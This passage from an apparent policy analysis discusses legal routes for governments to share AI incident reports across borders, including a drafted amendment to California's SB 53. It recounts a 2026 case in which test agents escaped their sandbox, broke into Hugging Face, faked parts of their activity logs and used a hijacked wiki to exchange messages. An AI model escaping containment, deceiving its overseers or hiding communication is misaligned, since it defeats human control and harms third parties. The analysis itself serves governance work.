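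A government could still withhold information. It has to supply only the data "available" to it, so it could say that an operator had not yet told it the cause. It might also hold back because any party or IAEA member can ask the agency for the details it has received, and the text doesn't specify whether the agency may refuse when the sender supplied them in confidence. A government sharing details of an AI incident with Canada would want to know whether a rival could obtain them this way.

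The convention also requires every party to name a contact point that is always available. The IAEA keeps the list up to date, so officials know whom to call in an emergency. This arrangement costs little and doesn't require any government to reveal secrets.

### What happened when countries did not want to tell

The convention has worked less well when a government preferred to stay silent. In autumn 2017, laboratories across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that does not occur naturally. *Another Russian Radiation Coverup*, by the volunteer radiation-monitoring group Safecast, quotes a scientific paper that attributed the isotope to a "sizeable, yet undeclared nuclear accident". Several European laboratories pointed to the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals. The Russian government and its nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that Mayak was the source.

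The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the release had no safety significance for other countries. The country where the accident happens makes that judgment first, and by the time others can dispute it, an urgent warning would no longer be much use.

Sharing is even weaker after military accidents. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian navy testing range near Nyonoksa killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels. Some Russian monitoring stations then stopped sending data. The Associated Press' *Russia says it's not obliged to share radiation levels data* (2019) reported Russia's response that sharing such data under the nuclear test ban treaty was voluntary. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* notes that the explosion also raised questions about Russia's openness under the separate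 1986 convention.

The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes military ones. It does not list nuclear weapons, and notifying others about weapons accidents is voluntary. American officials later said the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile. If so, Russia could argue about whether the device was a reactor or a weapon, and whether enough radiation could have crossed a border to matter.

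Despite these cases, the convention gives governments an agreed procedure for accidents they are willing to admit, and it makes silence a possible breach of international law. But it hasn't stopped a powerful country from denying an accident when the evidence pointed to it.

### Speed, content, consent and trust

| Field | Speed | Content | Company consent | Trust between the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
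| Medicines | No deadline; a written commitment must already exist | Commercial information; trade secrets under stricter conditions | Not needed on public-health grounds; for trade secrets, needed unless the government is certified | High |
| Medical devices | No deadline, though members aim to report before a recall | A 28-field form, with attachments if useful | Not needed; the manufacturer may comment | High for confidential reports; lower for the rest |
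| Competition law | No deadline; officials assess each request | Evidence from investigations, but not merger filings | Not needed under an agreement; otherwise a waiver | Very high, with equal help in return |
| Nuclear accidents | "Forthwith", with details to follow promptly | A short alert, then eight kinds of facts | Not needed | Low |

Only the nuclear convention requires immediate notice. Regulators of medicines and devices usually investigate for weeks, and antitrust cases can last years, so the absence of a deadline does less harm there. A spreading AI agent is more like a nuclear accident, because other countries need to hear about it quickly. The old device exchange suggests that reports could arrive late without a deadline, since its members complained that they mostly heard about problems once manufacturers were already dealing with them.

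Regulators in other fields share anything from a few facts to whole case files, and they attach much stricter conditions to the files. The FDA links conditions to sensitivity most clearly. It asks for a promise of confidentiality before it shares commercial information and a formal certification before it shares trade secrets. An AI authority could likewise set different conditions for different parts of an incident report, because the facts in a report vary widely in sensitivity.

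All four systems let governments share at least some information over a company's objection, usually because the public is in danger or, in antitrust, to enforce the law. When no agreement exists, a waiver from the company can still help governments share information, but the company can refuse to give one.

### What carries over to AI?

Several features would work for AI without much change. The FDA can share a report abroad without losing the ability to keep it secret at home, and the same protection would be useful to any American office that shares AI reports. The FDA's protection for foreign warnings would also be useful, because Canada will be reluctant to tell the United States about a Canadian developer if a journalist could then obtain the file through a records request. Governments could set up a round-the-clock contact list without changing the law.

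Officials could also apply the antitrust law's concern with state-owned competitors to subsidies such as Canada's support for Cohere, though a subsidy may not strictly be a "proprietary interest". Notifying developers of leaks would help too, since a developer that knows its report was stolen can at least change the passwords and fix the weaknesses that the report describes.

Other features fit AI incident reports badly. The rules on medicines and competition depend on each country having an agency that does roughly the same job. Most countries have a drug regulator, but few have a regulator of frontier AI, and this gap is also an obstacle under Article 78. The antitrust requirement to return all copies is hard to check with digital files, and it makes little sense for a warning, since the recipient would still know that the model is dangerous after returning the copies.

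Medical device regulators still send their reports by email, and the guidance mentions a more secure system only as something to explore later. Email may be acceptable for a report on a faulty hip implant, but it would be a poor way to send a description of how an AI model got around its safeguards, because criminals and intelligence agencies would want that information.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on detection. Radioactive material drifts across borders, and laboratories can often identify the isotope and trace it to a region. The Soviet Union had to admit to Chernobyl partly because other countries could measure the fallout. An escaped AI agent also leaves traces on the machines it attacks, but investigators in another country might see only ordinary malicious software, with no sign of its model or country of origin. A government can therefore hide an AI incident more easily than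 a nuclear one, and has less reason to fear a duty to notify.

### What works between rivals?

China's place in these four systems is probably the best evidence of what the US-China channel can achieve. The United States appears to have no agreement with China under the antitrust law, and in 2022 the FDA listed no confidentiality commitment with a Chinese agency. Systems that depend on one government vouching that another will keep information secret seem to exclude rivals, even in fields with less military importance than AI.

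The United States and China both belong to the nuclear convention and the device exchange, neither of which requires them to share trade secrets with each other. The convention covers a limited list of facts that neighboring countries need, and the device exchange lets an authority send sensitive reports to a smaller group.

The device model has a drawback for China, because the sender decides what counts as confidential. In 2016 authorities outside the EU restricted 80% of their reports. If American officials did the same with AI incidents, China would miss most of them and might conclude that the United States wasn't serious about sharing. The United States could reach the same conclusion about China. A fixed list of facts, as in the nuclear convention, limits the sender's discretion, since neither side can omit the time, place and nature of an accident just by calling them sensitive.

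Even a fixed list would probably fail for military AI. The nuclear powers left weapons accidents out of the binding duty to report in 1986, months after Chernobyl had shown the harm of keeping accidents secret. The United States and China have not had an AI disaster of that kind, and their armed forces have at least as much reason to hide failures. An AI agreement on the nuclear model would therefore be most likely to work for civilian incidents like the one in Fresno and Vancouver.

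## How could notification be made lawful without exposing developers' secrets?

Governments can protect most of a developer's secrets by separating the warning from the incident report. Officials can usually send a short warning under existing law. To send the report, they need a legal power to share it and a recipient that will keep it secret, and no jurisdiction seems to have both for AI incidents. Developers can also report to each affected country themselves, as OpenAI did when it told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

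### Five routes

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, except where a law sets a deadline.

| Route | What it needs | Speed in an emergency | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing power in the reporting law | An amendment, which could take a year or more | Hours, once in force | The recipient may leak or misuse the report |
| Confidentiality arrangement signed in advance | A suitable foreign agency, and months of negotiation | Hours, once signed | Gives officials no power to share; likely to exclude rivals |
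| Developer's consent at filing | An extra question on a form | Immediate, for the facts it covers | Developers can refuse; gives officials no power to share |
| Short notice written by the government | A template and an official allowed to send it | Hours | Engineers abroad will need more detail |
| Direct filing by the developer | A reporting law in each affected country | 24 hours to 15 days under most current laws | Countries without a law; some internal models |

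The short notice is the easiest to start using, because it mainly requires preparation. Officials could agree on a template that covers what is happening, where, which systems are at risk, what to do and whom to call, none of which requires revealing a trade secret.

Developers could write a shareable notice themselves. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that the law could require only a simple notice at first when a full report would interfere with containing an incident. A state could ask developers to leave confidential information out of that notice so that officials could forward it without editing. The developer's lawyers would probably make the notice vague, but it would still be more useful than a detailed warning that arrived a week later.

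Consent is also easy to arrange. SB 53 lists what California's reporting form must include but doesn't rule out optional questions, so California could add one about which facts the state may share abroad. Illinois could ask for consent before an incident, because from January 2027 large developers there must file a disclosure statement every year, and the state agency can decide what information to require. A developer could agree in that statement to share the date, the harm and the affected systems, and decide about other facts if an incident occurred.

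A developer's consent would satisfy the Trade Secrets Act if the report went to the federal government, but it would not give California or Illinois a power that their laws don't grant. A developer also can't consent on behalf of other companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software and in JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI's consent would not have covered information that Hugging Face or JFrog wanted to keep secret.

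Confidentiality arrangements matter most in Europe, where officials already have the power to share reports. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its allies to use that power, because the AI Office will receive information that could help protect Americans. They accept that the system would have upfront costs but think not trying would be a missed opportunity. The experience of drug regulators suggests that many friendly countries would sign such arrangements but China would not, so the arrangements would do little for the US-China channel.

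California, by contrast, lacks a clear power to send incident reports to foreign governments, even those that promise secrecy. Only an amendment to SB 53 would solve this. Legislators may soon have a reason to reopen the law, since OpenAI now wants California to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Model wording for a sharing power

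The following clause could be added to SB 53's reporting section, which currently ends at subdivision (j).

> (k) The Office of Emergency Services may disclose information from a critical safety incident report to recipients outside the United States, in addition to those named in subdivision (e), as follows:
>
> (1) *Recipients.* The Office may disclose information to a foreign public authority or international organization responsible for public safety, cybersecurity, or the oversight or testing of artificial intelligence, or to a foreign government's designated contact point for AI incidents. The recipient must first state in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information confidential and will do so.
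>
> (2) *Purposes.* The Office may disclose only what the recipient reasonably needs to reduce harm from the incident, investigate harm within its jurisdiction, or prevent a similar incident. It may disclose a trade secret only with the owner's written consent. The Office shall decide what is a trade secret after considering the developer's explanation.
>
> (3) *Further disclosure.* The recipient must agree to use the information only for these purposes, not to share it with anyone else without the Office's written permission, and to report any leak promptly.
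>
> (4) *Emergencies.* If the Office reasonably believes that an incident poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure outside the United States, it may give any foreign public authority the facts needed to reduce that risk. Paragraphs (1) to (3) do not apply. These facts may include a trade secret only if people could not otherwise protect themselves, and may never include model weights.
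>
> (5) *Notice to the developer.* The Office shall tell the developer what it is disclosing, and to whom, at least five business days in advance or, in an emergency, within 24 hours afterwards. The developer may object, but an objection does not prevent disclosure.
>
> (6) *Effect.* The Office shall send the federal government a copy of each disclosure. Disclosure does not waive any public-records exemption, and information that a foreign authority supplies in confidence is exempt. This subdivision applies only to reports filed after it takes effect.

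The rule defines eligible recipients by what they do, so it is wider than the EU's, which allows only regulators. A Canadian cybersecurity agency, a British institute that tests models, or a foreign ministry that its government had made the contact point could qualify. An international organization would have to be able to refuse its own members' requests for the file, because otherwise it could not truthfully promise secrecy.

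The main objection to letting a state choose foreign recipients is constitutional, because California would be deciding which governments it trusts. The clause reduces that risk by applying the same test to every country and keeping the federal government informed. California would also receive a promise without giving one in return, which makes the exchange look less like an agreement that needs the consent of Congress. A court might still object if the office accepted Canada's promise and rejected an identical one from China. Congress could avoid the problem by putting similar wording in a federal law, but neither current federal proposal includes any.

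The permitted purposes include preventing a similar incident. Without this purpose, once the danger had passed, California could share information only with countries investigating harm of their own, and other countries might repeat the same mistake. Critics could fairly complain that the purpose would justify almost any request, since every regulator can claim that it wants to learn. But protecting trade secrets is a better safeguard than removing the purpose. Canada could learn that an agent had rented servers with stolen passwords, but not how the developer had trained it.

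Limits on further disclosure are hard to enforce. If a Canadian official gave the report to a rival developer, California's only real sanction would be to stop sharing, and by then the rival would have read it. The clause therefore keeps trade secrets out of ordinary disclosures instead of relying on the recipient's promise not to pass them on. A smaller amount of sensitive information, such as the name of an unreleased model, would still be at risk if the office decided it was not a trade secret.

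The emergency exception is the most dangerous part of the clause. It lets the office contact a government that hasn't agreed to keep the information confidential, and the information people most need may be about an unpatched flaw, which a hostile government could exploit before anyone fixed it. The office doesn't have to share those details, though, and can often give a safety instruction instead. For example, telling a warehouse to disconnect its refrigeration controls protects it without explaining how to attack one. Occasionally no instruction will be enough, and officials will have to weigh the risk of revealing the flaw against the risk of withholding it. The clause leaves that choice to them because a rule written in advance would probably get some cases badly wrong.

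Developers will dislike being notified of a transfer without being able to veto it. Safety advocates will point out that five business days gives a developer enough time to ask a court to block the transfer. That delay seems tolerable when nobody is in immediate danger, and it gives the developer a chance to catch mistakes, such as a password left in an attachment. A legislature might want to allow later notice when the police suspect the developer of a crime.

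The last paragraph addresses the risk that sending a report to Canada would make it available to journalists in California. It also excludes older reports, which protects the state from claims that it broke a promise of secrecy. The clause doesn't cover the risk summaries that large developers file about their internal models. Arnold and Llerena call it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing these summaries even within the United States, and legislators would probably want to fix that first.

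### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Only California's law was in force among the three state laws, and it probably did not require a report. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the items on stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was far too small for the item on catastrophes. That leaves the item on models that deceive their developer, which Arnold and Llerena split into three conditions.

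One condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. According to Mission Local, the evaluation group METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so this condition now looks easier to meet.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, and certainly not to produce an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it treats it as covering the kind of test that OpenAI was running.

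They are most doubtful about the last condition, that the deception "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has since supplied a counterargument by calling the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A regulator could cite this against OpenAI, but a court might still want a closer link to mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

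European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required the incident to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that drove most of the attack was for internal use only. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, not accidental escapes.

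However, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that it was already available in Europe. According to OpenAI, Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol's involvement gives the AI Office a much stronger claim to a report than the internal model alone would. OpenAI could answer that it was testing Sol with reduced safeguards, not selling it in that form. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

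Whether or not the law required it to, OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, both informed the Commission before the public knew. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission seems to have heard within about a day.

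The record on other authorities is thin:

- **California.** There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services, even voluntarily.
- **American federal authorities.** OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported, but did not name them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also refers to unnamed law enforcement agencies. The White House was monitoring the incident after OpenAI's announcement, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, but it is not clear whether it had heard earlier.
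- **The European Union.** The date and contents of the formal report do not appear to be public.
- **Other countries.** No government outside the EU is known to have received an official report, either from OpenAI or from another government.

OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on unintended AI behavior, according to PYMNTS. Some of those agencies may have received private briefings about the Hugging Face attack. Officials in Ottawa or Tokyo who weren't briefed presumably learned of it from OpenAI's blog.

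A foreign authority received an official report directly from the company. No American agency is known to have passed one on. A sharing power in SB 53 would not have changed this, since California probably had no right to a report.

No legal route could have produced a warning before someone understood what was happening. The agents first got onto the internet on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI linked them to the intrusion at Hugging Face. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but those handling the security response in July did not understand what it meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a warning on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

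### What direct filing achieves

When a developer files its own report in Brussels, most of the legal obstacles to onward sharing disappear. California's recipient list doesn't apply to the developer, and neither does the Trade Secrets Act. The developer also decides how to describe its secrets, and European officials must protect what they receive. act legal notes that the Commission doesn't consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

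Direct filing also lets the foreign authority question the developer. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. A Canadian official with a copy of California's four-item report could not send such requests. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

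But developers may not report everything that the AI Office would like to know. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, in ways that independent researchers describe as attempts to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Euractiv reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv reported that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed a report but would not give its date. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and the AI Office might not have learned of it if it had relied on OpenAI alone.

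Most countries have no AI incident reporting law. In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only the EU and China as having incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, although China has no reporting law specific to frontier models. The American state laws and Vietnam's came later. Canada and the United Kingdom still have no comparable law. A Chinese developer might need the Chinese government's permission to send its logs to a European regulator.

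Even the European duty may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises this question. If Küsters is right, the duty is weakest where companies test their most capable models. He wants the Commission to explain how developers should report incidents from testing, through the Code of Practice, guidance or a separate mechanism. He points out that aviation investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. That seems a sensible model, because an accident during testing can also harm bystanders.

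More direct filing would mean more paperwork, since each country has its own definitions and deadlines. A common form would help, and governments could also agree to accept each other's forms. It would be even better to require developers to warn any country where they know their models are hurting people, even if they sell nothing there. No current AI law clearly requires this.

### The quickest lawful warning to Vancouver

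The quickest lawful warning in the invented incident is a phone call from the developer in San Francisco to the police in Vancouver. No confidentiality clause stops a company from describing its own accident. The developer could tell the police that its programming agent had escaped and was attacking refrigeration controls, and give them the addresses of the rented servers. It should call Fresno at the same time.

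The developer might not know about Vancouver, or might prefer to say nothing. Then the quickest option is a short notice from California's cybersecurity center, which could read:

> Malicious software is disabling refrigeration controls in warehouses. It caused an ammonia leak in Fresno and may have caused the one in Vancouver. It may still be active. Disconnect refrigeration controls from the internet and call this number for updates.

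The notice doesn't mention AI. It would help responders to know they were dealing with an AI agent, because an agent may change its methods when they block it. But this would be the first fact in the notice that the developer could call confidential. Under current law, a cautious official would ask the developer for permission to add it, or pass the information to the federal cybersecurity agency, which has a clearer mandate to work with Canada. If SB 53 contained the emergency exception, the official could add the words "an AI agent running on rented servers" and tell the developer the next day.

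If the developer had consented to sharing when it filed its report, the federal government could later send Canada the developer's description of how the agent spreads. Without that consent, the cybersecurity agency could probably still supply the server addresses. A report to the EU's AI Office would not help Vancouver much, because the developer might not have to file one if the model had never been on the European market, and the office has no arrangement that would let it pass the report to Canada.

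Under the model clause, California could send Canada its own copy of the report once the emergency was over, after giving the developer a week's notice. Unless California also asked developers for more than four items, the report would be only half a page long, and Canadian engineers might find it disappointing.
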